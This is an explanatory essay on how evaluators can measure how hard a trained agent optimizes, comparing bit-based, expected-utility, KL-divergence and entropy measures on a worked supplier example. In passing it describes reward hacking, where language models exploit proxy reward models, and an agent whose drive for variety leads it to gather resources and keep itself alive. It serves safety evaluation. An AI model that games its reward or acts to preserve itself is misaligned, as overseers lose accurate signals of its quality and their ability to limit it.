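# Measuring how hard a trained agent optimizes

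## What optimizing hard means, and what must be fixed before it can be measured

Optimization strength is how hard an agent pushes outcomes toward the best possible result for some goal. Two agents with the same goal can differ greatly in optimization strength. A purchasing program told to save money might accept the first decent offer, or it might contact every supplier it can find and negotiate each price as low as possible. An evaluator has to judge where a trained agent falls in that range, usually before anyone puts it to work. The agent could be a game-playing program, a robot or a language model that carries out office tasks. Because its behavior came from training, nobody wrote down the rule it follows, and the evaluator can't look up the answer in the code.

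A weak optimizer is an agent whose optimization strength stays below a stated limit for every goal of concern. In an example from *Mild optimization*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, a weak optimizer asked to paint one car pink does so and then stops. Giving an agent a goal with a ceiling, such as one pink car, doesn't guarantee this behavior. The agent can never be quite certain that the car is pink, so a strong optimizer can always keep working to raise its chance of success, for example from 0.999 to 0.9999. A small footprint doesn't make an agent weak either, because an agent that works hard to drive its side effects to zero is strongly optimizing for a small footprint. Some designs, such as quantilizers, which pick at random among the better options, are meant to have a limit on optimization built in.

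### Why anyone wants a weak optimizer

A written goal is an imperfect proxy for what people want. It tends to match what they want at ordinary outcomes and to fail at extreme ones. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. Most people know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

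*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law. The most relevant here is the one it calls extremal. Pushing the proxy to an extreme value moves the world into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, much as a wind gauge may read low in winds stronger than its makers planned for. The paper also points out that the size of the problem depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, which is why optimization strength is worth measuring.

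*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the mechanism with a small calculation. A text generator has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature that the third answer has a lot of, and comes out at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward ranks the two common answers correctly, so a gentle push toward higher reward favors the better one. A maximizer always chooses the third answer, which has the highest reward but the lowest quality, and average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.4.

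Some experiments show the same rise and fall, but not all do. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized language models against proxy reward models, which are networks trained to predict a judge's preferences. The judge was a larger "gold" reward model, and its score rose and then fell as optimization went on. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader search over small simulated worlds with randomly drawn goals and proxies, and found a drop in the true score in 19.3% of experiments. That is common enough to worry about, though about four in five experiments showed no such drop. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern in large language models, where high reward goes with real quality early in training but reflects superficial features once the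 outputs drift into regions where the reward is unreliable.

Theory suggests that the frequency of very large errors in the proxy helps decide between the two. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as the true goal plus an error, $M = G + \xi$, and ask what happens to $G$ when someone keeps only the options with the highest $M$. Suppose the proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.99. By their formula, if the errors follow a bell curve, the proxy stays useful until selection narrows to roughly the top one in fifty billion options. If huge errors are more common than under a bell curve, selecting fewer than the top 14% can backfire. With such errors and a correlation of 0.9, that limit rises to just under half.

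Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then allowed the error to depend on the goal and distinguished four possible results. The proxy may stay informative throughout. It may lose its correlation with the goal while the goal still rises to its maximum, which they call the benign case. The goal may stall short of its maximum, or it may fall to its minimum. The main argument for optimizing weakly is that an evaluator rarely knows which of these results applies, because extreme outcomes are rarely sampled.

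### Policies, baselines and two formulas

A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent turns what it observes into actions. In symbols it is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. A utility function $u$ gives each outcome a numerical score and so stands for a goal; researchers call it reward when it serves as the training signal. For a single decision, the average score a policy earns is

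$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[u] = \sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a).$$

A baseline, $b(a)$, is the distribution of actions or outcomes to expect if the agent did not optimize.

Suppose an agent must choose one of eight suppliers, which save 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7 units of money. Utility is the money saved. The baseline is uniform, so each supplier has a probability of 1/8. Four agents face this choice:

| Agent | Policy | Expected savings |
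|---|---|---|
| Random | Any of the eight suppliers, with equal probability | 3.5 |
| Top-two | The supplier that saves 6 or the one that saves 7, with equal probability | 6.5 |
| Maximizer | Always the supplier that saves 7 | 7 |
| Habit | Always the supplier that saves 3 | 3 |

Two quantities from information theory describe policies like these. Entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's actions are:

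$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log_2 \pi(a).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, b) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}.$$

A coin that lands heads 90% of the time is 0.53 bits from a fair coin, and a coin that always lands heads is 1 bit from it. Measured in the other direction, the fair coin is infinitely far from the always-heads coin, because it sometimes lands tails and the other never does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. When the second distribution comes from a known policy, such as the same model before reinforcement learning, that policy is called the reference policy. Neither formula contains $u$, so a policy can be predictable, or far from the baseline, without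 getting any closer to the goal.

### Two definitions of an optimizer

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system by its behavior. Such a system tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. One example is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeated small corrections. If someone overwrites its current estimate with another number halfway through, it still gets to 1.414. A ball in a valley also meets the definition, as does a tree, which can sprout a new trunk after someone cuts it down. Billiard balls in motion don't, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest.

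Strength comes in degrees on this definition. Gravity alone won't carry the ball past a barrier, but a robot built to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over. The robot and valley together withstand more kinds of disturbance than the valley alone, so Flint counts them as a stronger optimizer. A reply in the forum exchange *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* applies the same test to AI. The Go program AlphaGo always plays to win, while a raw language model moves toward a quite different outcome when its prompt changes.

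Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly within the system. They use a bottle cap, an example that Flint credits to Daniel Filan, to show that behavior alone can't determine whether something is an optimizer. Water stays in a capped bottle far more reliably than in an open one, so a definition based only on whether a result improves when the object is present would class the cap as an optimizer of water retention. Under their definition the cap is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching.

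The cap also fails Flint's test, but for a different reason: nothing brings back water that gets out. The two definitions differ instead on the ball and the tree, which home in on a target without comparing options.

Both definitions are useful to an evaluator. Behavior causes the damage, and tests can observe it. But tests cover only some situations, and the internal definition helps predict behavior in the others. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may competently head for the red objects. An agent that computes its actions by searching for whatever scores well on its own objective will probably keep pursuing that objective in situations the tests didn't cover. So it seems best to use "strength" for behavior and to treat an internal search as evidence about how strength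 will carry over to new situations.

### Strength, ability, effort and consistency

Research in this field conflates four properties. Strength concerns where the agent pushes outcomes. Ability is the best it could do if it tried. Effort is how much it uses of that ability and of resources such as computing time. Consistency is whether it acts the same way every time it faces the same situation.

The habit agent is perfectly consistent and saves less than the random agent. The top-two agent is less consistent than the maximizer and nearly as strong. An agent can also be strong with very little effort, as when a program saves 7 units by looking up the best supplier in a stored list.

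Ability is the most troublesome of the four. A fifth agent might always take the supplier that saves 5, either because it can't read the price lists of the two better suppliers or because it can but stops looking once it has found a good option. Its choices would be the same in both cases, but a better document reader would turn it into a maximizer in the first case and might not change it at all in the second.

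The confusion shows up in real measurements. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) scored an agent on grids with obstacles, using the share of its moves that were optimal, the entropy of its actions and their distance from the optimal policy. On harder grids, including larger ones, its moves became less optimal and more uncertain, though the task was still to reach the goal. A simpler explanation is that the agent had more trouble finding its way, but reading the scores as strength would imply that it optimized less hard for the goal whenever the grid was larger.

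### Whose goal, which baseline, which variables

Claude Shannon's theory of communication turned "information", once a vague word, into a quantity that engineers can measure in bits across very different settings. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raises the possibility of doing the same for optimization. Even with a measure in bits, an evaluator must make three choices before applying it.

One thing to fix is which goal to score the agent against. It could be what the designers want, the reward used in training, or the goal the agent appears to pursue. The habit agent does worst of the four at saving money, but it perfectly maximizes the goal "buy from the supplier that saves 3". Hubinger and colleagues observe that any object, even a brick, optimizes perfectly if the goal awards 1 point for whatever it does and 0 for anything else. So the evaluator has to restrict which goals count. *Measuring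 Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers three ways to do this, with a measure that can take a known utility function, a class of candidate utility functions, or a set of variables.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any restriction will be enough. They ask how an observer could tell the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. The score does depend on the model, but an evaluator who states the goal in advance can still discover that an agent pushes hard toward it, and can still be wrong about that. The main difficulty for safety is that an agent may have goals nobody thought to list.

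The baseline matters just as much. The random agent's 3.5 units is the natural point of comparison only because the baseline treats all eight suppliers alike. If the company's staff already picked the best supplier nine times out of ten, the maximizer would hardly stand out. Using "what would happen without it" as the baseline can count things that aren't optimizers and miss things that are. Flint discusses another of Filan's examples, in which a person would earn nothing without their liver, yet nobody thinks the liver is optimizing a bank balance. Filan's later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, describes the opposite problem, with optimizers whose goals would have been achieved equally well without them. If a second buyer would choose the same supplier whenever the maximizer didn't, the maximizer makes no difference to the savings and scores zero against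 this baseline.

Finally, the evaluator must decide which variables to watch. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese badly looks the same as one that wanders at random. Test environments that leave something out have the same problem. An agent in a sandbox with no money may show no sign of pursuing money, but the evaluator can't learn from this what the agent would do with a bank account.

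## Scoring outcomes against what would have happened anyway

The simplest way to score an agent is to look at its results and ask how likely they were without it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, sketched a measure of this kind in *Optimization* (2008) and developed it a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). First rank the possible outcomes by how well they serve the goal. Then add up the baseline probability of every outcome at least as good as the one the agent got, and take minus the base-2 logarithm of the sum:

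$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y:\,u(y)\,\ge\,u(x)} b(y).$$

The result is in bits of optimization. An agent scores about 20 bits if the baseline would do as well only one time in a million, and each further bit halves that chance. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable when the probabilities are extremely small. In Yudkowsky's example, hardly any of the possible arrangements of a Toyota Corolla's atoms would make a vehicle of any kind.

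If a policy can lead to several outcomes, its score is the average over them. In the supplier example, only one of the eight suppliers saves at least 7, so the maximizer scores 3 bits. The supplier that saves 6 is worth 2 bits, which gives the top-two agent an average of 2.5. Five of the eight suppliers save at least 3, so the habit agent scores $-\log_2(5/8)$, or about 0.68.

The random agent gets about 1.09 bits, although it isn't optimizing. Only the worst outcome scores zero, so any agent that sometimes does better than the worst has a positive average. With very many finely graded options, a random agent would average 1.44 bits. Alex Altair says in a footnote to *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) that he would prefer an average state to score zero. His companion post, *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), subtracts the average score that the system would get by default.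 Subtracting 1.09 bits here leaves the maximizer with 1.91 bits, the top-two agent with 1.41, the random agent with 0 and the habit agent with −0.41.

The surplus matters more when an agent makes many choices, and it's safer to score the total outcome than to add up the raw scores. Over ten purchases, the habit agent's raw scores add up to 6.8 bits, which might look like real effort. Scored once on its total savings of 30 units, it gets about 0.37 bits, because random buying would do at least as well more than three-quarters of the time. The maximizer gets 30 bits either way.

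Yudkowsky reads the score as a measure of how surprising the result would be if no optimizer were present. He concludes that highly optimized results are strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out a gap in this argument. If every optimizer that could plausibly be present would reach at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone does that well only once in 1,024 tries. A score in bits measures how far up the ranking the result lies, but what that implies about the result's cause depends on the alternative causes.

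### Why rank isn't enough

A more serious fault is that the measure uses only the order of the outcomes. *Optimisation Measures* (mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives an example with three outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4 in utility, that are equally likely under the baseline. A policy that always gets 3 scores $-\log_2(2/3)$, or 0.58 bits. A policy that flips a coin between 0 and 4 scores 0 bits half the time and 1.58 the other half, for an average of 0.79. The gamble gets the higher score, though its expected utility is 2 and the sure thing's is 3. It is even worse than not optimizing, since the baseline's expected utility is 2.33.

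Averaging is a problem because it treats bits as utilities. The step from 0 to 3 is 0.58 bits and the step from 3 to 4 is 1 bit, but these sizes depend only on the baseline probabilities, not on the goal.

Altair thinks optimization needs only a ranking of outcomes. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he agrees that a ranking from A (worst) to E (best) isn't enough to decide whether a 70% chance of D and 30% of B is better than a 60% chance of E and 40% of A. He thinks this is a problem for agents, which have to choose between gambles, but not for optimization in general. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) replies that nearly every interesting environment is uncertain, so anyone who compares agents will end up assigning numbers to outcomes. That seems right for trained agents, which constantly choose under uncertainty.

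### Putting the size of the gains back in

Altair had himself tried to use utilities in *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012). He wanted the score to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted a constant score to mean exponential growth, because he expected optimizers to improve themselves. This led him to the rate of change of expected utility divided by its absolute size. For a single choice, the equivalent is

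$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[u]-\mathbb{E}_b[u]}{\left|\mathbb{E}_b[u]\right|}.$$

The maximizer scores $(7-3.5)/3.5 = 1$. But a utility function has no natural zero. Adding 100 to every supplier's utility would not change any sensible agent's choice, yet it lowers the maximizer's score to 0.03. If the baseline averages zero, the score is undefined. Altair noticed this problem and suggested that real optimizers might have a true zero, the point at which they have no resources left, but it is unclear where that point would be for a purchasing program.

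A commenter on the post had the better idea of dividing by the standard deviation of the utilities of the agent's options. In the supplier example, the standard deviation is 2.29, so the maximizer scores 1.53. Adding 100 to every utility or counting the money in different units does not change the score.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to keep the score in bits as well. It measures each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome, then calculates what share of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The supplier that saves 7 accounts for 7 of the 28 total units, or a quarter, so the maximizer scores 2 bits.

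This version does even worse on the case with utilities 0, 3 and 4. The two better outcomes together supply all the utility, so a sure 3 scores 0 bits, while the gamble scores 0.40. The score also depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome can't happen. Suppose the list includes an imaginary supplier that loses a million units and has a baseline probability of zero. Every real supplier is now about a million units above the worst, so the differences between them hardly count. The maximizer's score rises to 3 bits, which is the score from rank alone, so the measure again loses the information about utility. The post's formula therefore contradicts its claim that inventing a terrible, impossible outcome can push the score as low as one likes.

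John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) starts from data compression. An efficient code gives short descriptions to outcomes that its model considers likely. Wentworth builds a model in which better outcomes are likelier:

$$m(x) = \frac{2^{u(x)}}{Z}, \qquad -\log_2 m(x) = \log_2 Z - u(x),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An optimizer then makes the world cheaper to describe in this code. The maximizer's outcome takes 0.99 bits to describe and the random agent's takes 4.49 on average, a difference of 3.5 bits.

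The maximizer also saves 3.5 more units of money than the random agent. The two differences match because description length is utility with its sign reversed and a constant added, as the second formula shows. If we count the money in hundredths of a unit, the difference becomes 350 bits. Wentworth points out this free scale factor himself. The scale matters for measuring an optimizer's strength, but not for his purpose, which was to find a new way to think about utility maximizers, as agents that make the world resemble a model.

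### Six conditions that lead back to expected utility

After these failures, mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down what a good measure should do. Write $\mathrm{OP}(b,\pi,u)$ for the score of policy $\pi$ against baseline $b$ and utility function $u$. Their conditions are:

1. Continuity: small changes in $b$, $\pi$ or $u$ make only small changes in the score.
2. Invariance under scaling: multiplying $u$ by a positive number doesn't change the score.
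3. Invariance under translation: adding a constant to $u$ doesn't change the score.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: the score is 0 if $\mathbb{E}_\pi[u]=\mathbb{E}_b[u]$.
5. Strict monotonicity: a policy with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. Convex-linearity: if an agent follows one policy with probability $\lambda$ and another otherwise, its score is the same weighted average of the two policies' scores.

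The last condition comes from the analogy with Shannon's theory, where each message carries some amount of information and entropy is the average. An informal seventh condition is that the measure be "interesting and not weird", and above all that it not just be expected utility under a new name.

They then prove that a measure meets the first six conditions exactly when it has the form

$$\mathrm{OP}(b,\pi,u) = a\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\pi[u]-\mathbb{E}_b[u]\bigr),$$

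where $a$ is a positive multiplier that may depend on the baseline and the utility function but not on the policy.

The proof starts from convex-linearity, which makes a policy's score the average of a score $f(x)$ given to each outcome. By strict monotonicity, averages of $f$ rank all gambles in the same order as averages of $u$. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, two functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant, so $f(x)=a\,u(x)+c$. The baseline must score zero, so $c=-a\,\mathbb{E}_b[u]$, which gives the formula. The two invariance conditions require $a$ to shrink in proportion as $u$ is scaled up. Conversely, it is easy to check that any measure of this form, with a continuous choice of $a$, meets all six conditions.

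So only the choice of unit remains. One option is to divide by the standard deviation, as the 2012 commenter suggested, which works whenever the baseline outcomes vary. The post leaves open that a cleverer multiplier might be interesting, but it treats the result as evidence against a mathematical theory of optimization modeled on Shannon's.

### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up convex-linearity. His measure starts from a quantity that ignores the goal, namely how far a policy disturbs the baseline, and uses KL divergence for it. The agent's score is the smallest disturbance that would have done at least as well on average:

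$$\mathrm{OP}_{+}(b,\pi,u) = \min_{q:\;\mathbb{E}_q[u]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[u]} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,b).$$

An agent that changes the world drastically for a small gain is scored only on the gain. The original post reverses the two distributions, using $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,q)$. In that order, an agent certain to get the best outcome gets an infinite score, because $q$ gives zero probability to other outcomes that are possible under $b$. The order used here gives the maximizer 3 bits.

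The top-two agent is a good illustration. Its policy is 2 bits from the baseline and saves 6.5 units on average. A policy that spreads its choices over all eight suppliers, with probabilities that fall off exponentially from the best to the worst, can save the same amount at a distance of only 1.62 bits. That is the agent's score, and the other 0.38 bits are wasted motion. (Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, which scores choices instead of outcomes, relies on policies of the same exponential shape.)

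When a policy does worse than the baseline, $\mathrm{OP}_{+}$ is zero. A second term then subtracts the smallest disturbance, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)$, to a distribution $q$ that does as well as the baseline did. The four agents compare as follows:

| Agent | Yudkowsky's measure (bits) | Gain in standard deviations | Garrabrant's measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-two | 2.5 | 1.31 | 1.62 |
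| Maximizer | 3 | 1.53 | 3 |
| Habit | 0.68 | −0.22 | −0.19 |

Garrabrant's measure also handles the troublesome case correctly. It gives the guaranteed 3 a score of 0.12 bits and the gamble between 0 and 4 a score slightly below zero.

Garrabrant's measure has an advantage over the standard-deviation score when there are many options. If a million suppliers offer evenly spaced savings, an agent that always takes the best one scores 1.73 standard deviations, and an agent that picks at random from the top 1% scores 1.71. Garrabrant's measure gives them 19.9 bits and 6.2 bits, a difference that an evaluator worried about Goodhart's law needs to see.

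Without convex-linearity, though, a measure can rate an agent as weak even if it takes the extreme option half the time. Consider an agent that flips a coin and then acts either like the random agent or like the maximizer. The average of their two scores is 1.5 bits, but Garrabrant's measure gives the mixture only 0.45 bits, because slightly favoring better suppliers would save just as much on average. Anyone who uses this measure to enforce a limit should also check how extreme the individual outcomes were.

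### Choosing the baseline

The maximizer scores 3 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, but only 0.15 bits against a baseline of staff who pick the best supplier nine times out of ten. Adding eight suppliers that save nothing to the original list raises the original score for the same purchase from 3 bits to 4.

In *Mathematical measures of optimization power*, Altair asks what "in the absence of" an optimizer could mean. It might mean that the optimizer is gone, that it is present but idle, or that it never existed. A commenter proposed replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. For an AI connected to the world by a network cable, every possible signal on the cable would be equally likely. This separates skill from physical reach. A paralyzed person wouldn't score lower for failing to raise an arm, since no signal from the brain would raise it.

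Altair objected that noise can be very destructive, since a car with random inputs swerves into things while a car with no inputs just sits there. The commenter answered that a car driven with zero intelligence is one that swerves into things.

Both baselines make sense, but they give very different scores. An agent that keeps the car parked earns bits when compared with random actions, but none when compared with doing nothing. The second result is closer to what a safety evaluator wants. However, if doing nothing always leads to the same outcome, any better outcome has a baseline probability of zero, so its score is infinite.

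A practical compromise is to use another agent as the baseline, as *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* suggests, and run both in the same environment. The evaluator must still decide when to score them. An agent that spends its first month preparing will score badly on day thirty and perhaps very well on day sixty.

Abram Demski's *Meaning and agency* (2023) raises a deeper worry, that building the baseline requires already knowing where the agent is. In an example taken from Yudkowsky, a friend is driving a visitor to the airport. The visitor can't predict any single turn but is confident of arriving. The visitor's real beliefs can't serve as the baseline because they already take the friend's competence into account. The baseline has to leave out the friend's purpose and keep everything else, which is possible only if one already knows that the friend is the agent. This is a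 strong objection to using the measure to find agents. It matters less to someone testing a trained model, who knows exactly which program to swap out. The objection applies again if other people or programs have adapted to the model, since swapping it out would change their behavior too.

### Easy feats, resources and the observer's knowledge

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. They are equally easy to press, yet pressing the first scores vastly more bits. This is true if the baseline covers all possible states of the world, but if it covers only the two presses, the better button scores 1 bit. The commenter anticipates this answer and replies that finding the right default is "the entire problem".

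A reader of Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) makes a similar complaint using two puzzles. One takes a single subtraction, while the other requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, a task for which no known method is always fast. Both could be set up so that a random guess has the same chance of success, and solving either would then earn the same number of bits.

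Whether the score should ignore difficulty depends on what it is for. In the comments on *Optimisation Measures*, a reader asks why, if they want more income, getting away with an armed robbery should count as less optimization than taking a menial job that pays more. The reply was that a measure of difficulty would be reasonable, but one may want to credit only useful optimization. For safety, ignoring difficulty is mostly an advantage, because an extreme outcome does the same damage whether it took a year of planning or one keystroke. But if an agent got a high score because it only had to press a button, we learn little about what it would do without the button.

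Time and computing power don't appear in the formula either. Critics of Yudkowsky's posts soon noted that the best optimizer, on this measure, is a program that tries every option. Armstrong replied that the outcome already reflects limits on time and computing power. For example, an AI that will be destroyed in a year unless it produces something scores zero if it spends that year on an exhaustive search. His critic answered that the same program would then have one score after ten minutes and another after ten years. Armstrong accepted this, and said that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, rather than to an abstract algorithm.

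The evaluator therefore has to state a budget. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, describes reporting either the score a model reaches on a fixed budget or the smallest budget on which it reaches a fixed score. The second measure has no finite value for a model that never reaches that score. Either method would work with bits of optimization. Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* suggests bits per unit of time, and Yudkowsky's *Optimization* suggests dividing by the resources used, though as a measure of intelligence. A limit on a weak optimizer also needs a budget, since an agent that stays below 5 bits in an hour may pass 10 in a week.

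A commenter on *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) recommends another option, measuring regret, which is the gap between the agent's payoff and the best payoff any strategy could achieve with the same resources. The maximizer's regret is 0 and the top-two agent's is 0.5. Measuring regret requires no baseline, but the evaluator has to know the best achievable payoff, which is rarely possible outside small examples.

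The last dispute is about whether the score depends on who measures it. A skeptic in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that a programmer who knows exactly what an algorithm will do is never surprised by it. If the score measures surprise, the algorithm would stop being an optimizer as soon as someone understood it. Altair replies that the score measures how surprised the programmer would be if they assumed no optimizer was present, regardless of what they know about the real one. The skeptic still objects that a supposed fact about the world should not depend on anyone's beliefs. In practice, evaluators can agree on a baseline and publish it before the test, so that they all compute the same number from the same outcomes.

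Publishing a baseline doesn't help if the evaluator has to score a plan before seeing its results, because the evaluator must then estimate what the plan will lead to, and the agent's own estimates may be better. Yudkowsky warns in *Optimization* that the evaluator will underrate the agent when they are. Underrating is the more dangerous error when checking whether an agent stays within a limit. The main warning sign he gives is that the agent's plans consistently turn out better than the evaluator expected.

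## Measuring how far a policy departs from randomness or from a reference policy

An evaluator can measure the policy itself without waiting for results. This is easiest with a language model, which computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it picks one. Anyone who can run the model can use these probabilities to calculate entropy and KL divergence. Neither calculation requires predicting what the actions will lead to, but because both leave out the goal, it isn't obvious how they relate to optimization.

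### Why predictability isn't enough

Optimizing and habit both tend to make an agent predictable. The maximizer and the habit agent each have a policy entropy of 0 bits, the top-two agent has 1 bit and the random agent has 3 bits. Ranking the four from lowest entropy to highest would tie the habit agent with the maximizer and put it ahead of the top-two agent, which saves more than twice as much as the habit agent.

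High entropy doesn't show that an agent optimizes weakly either. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) describes agents whose only objective is variety, measured as the entropy of their future paths. One was placed in a simulated building with four rooms and a little food in each. Every step used energy, and an agent that ran out could never move again. A random walker died before it had seen much of the building. The variety-seeking agent stored enough food to explore all four rooms, and when its energy ran low, it headed for food with little or no variation in its moves.

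An agent that maximizes long-run randomness gathers resources and keeps itself alive, because a dead agent can't behave randomly. An evaluator who tested it while it was hungry would measure an entropy near 0.

### The most random policy for each level of savings

Entropy becomes more useful when set against reward. Fix the expected savings at some level $U$ and look for the most random policy that reaches it. This means maximizing entropy under two constraints, that the savings average $U$ and that the probabilities add up to 1. With a multiplier for each constraint, and natural logarithms for convenience, the quantity to maximize is

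$$-\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a) + \beta\Bigl(\sum_a \pi(a)u(a)-U\Bigr)+\lambda\Bigl(\sum_a\pi(a)-1\Bigr).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero gives $-\ln\pi(a)-1+\beta u(a)+\lambda=0$. The logarithm of each probability is therefore a constant plus $\beta u(a)$, and so

$$\pi_\beta(a)=\frac{e^{\beta u(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta u(a')}}.$$

Entropy is a concave function, so this solution is the unique maximum. The formula is called a softmax, and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. At $\beta=0$ the policy is uniform, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the maximizer.

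For the policy to save 6.5 units on average, $\beta$ has to be about 1.10. The policy then uses the best supplier 67% of the time, the second best 22%, the third best 7% and the other five a combined 4%. Its entropy is 1.38 bits. For the policy to save only 3 units on average, $\beta$ has to be slightly negative, because choosing at random already saves 3.5. Its entropy can then be as high as 2.97 bits. The table gives all entropies in bits.

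| Agent | Expected savings | Entropy | Highest entropy at those savings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Top-two | 6.5 | 1 | 1.38 | 0.38 |
| Maximizer | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Habit | 3 | 0 | 2.97 | 2.97 |

The gap is the predictability that the savings don't explain. The habit agent could save just as much by choosing almost at random, so something other than money must account for nearly all of its regularity. It could be another goal, a fixed rule or an inability to deal with the other seven suppliers, and an evaluator can't tell which from the gap alone. The top-two agent's gap is the 0.38 bits of wasted motion that Garrabrant's measure left out, and it comes from never using the third-best supplier. A large gap is a reason to look for a goal that isn't on the evaluator's list. A gap of zero shows only that the agent is on the frontier, which has the random agent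 at one end and the maximizer at the other.

Strength relates to position along the frontier. Each further unit of savings requires giving up $\beta$ nats of entropy, and $\beta$ rises as the savings do. The first half unit, from 3.5 to 4, reduces entropy by about 0.03 bits, while the last, from 6.5 to 7, reduces it by 1.38 bits, almost half of the random agent's 3 bits.

### KL divergence as a budget

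Uniform randomness is a poor baseline for a language model, because a model that picked its tokens uniformly would write gibberish. Researchers usually measure KL divergence from a different reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). With the random agent as the reference, KL divergence is 0 bits for the random agent, 2 for the top-two agent, and 3 for both the maximizer and the habit agent. When the reference is uniform over eight options, KL divergence equals 3 bits minus the entropy, so the maximizer and the habit agent remain tied.

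The tie matters less when KL divergence is used as a safety limit, because an agent's KL divergence caps its score on Garrabrant's measure. That measure scores an agent by the smallest KL divergence among policies that do at least as well on average. The agent's own policy is one of these, so its score can't exceed its own KL divergence, whatever the utility function. A policy within 2 bits of the reference can't score above 2 bits for saving money, or for a goal nobody thought to list. The habit agent's 3 bits are also correct in this sense, since no agent could be better at buying from the supplier that saves 3. This is the best argument for using KL divergence to define a weak optimizer, but it takes the reference policy as given. If that policy already optimizes hard for some goal, a copy of it has a KL divergence of 0 and optimizes just as hard.

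The usual way to enforce a budget is to subtract a penalty during training, so that the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[u]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The solution is again a softmax, but weighted by the reference policy: $\pi(a)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{\beta u(a)}$. A heavier penalty means a smaller $\beta$ and a policy closer to the reference.

Best-of-$n$ sampling spends a budget with no training at all. It draws $n$ answers from the reference policy, scores each with the reward and keeps the highest. Researchers long calculated its KL divergence as exactly $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound:

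$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\le\;\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=4$ the bound is $1.386-0.75=0.636$ nats, or 0.92 bits. For $n=1000$ it is $6.908-0.999=5.909$ nats, or 8.5 bits. Taking 250 times as many samples raises the bound only about ninefold.

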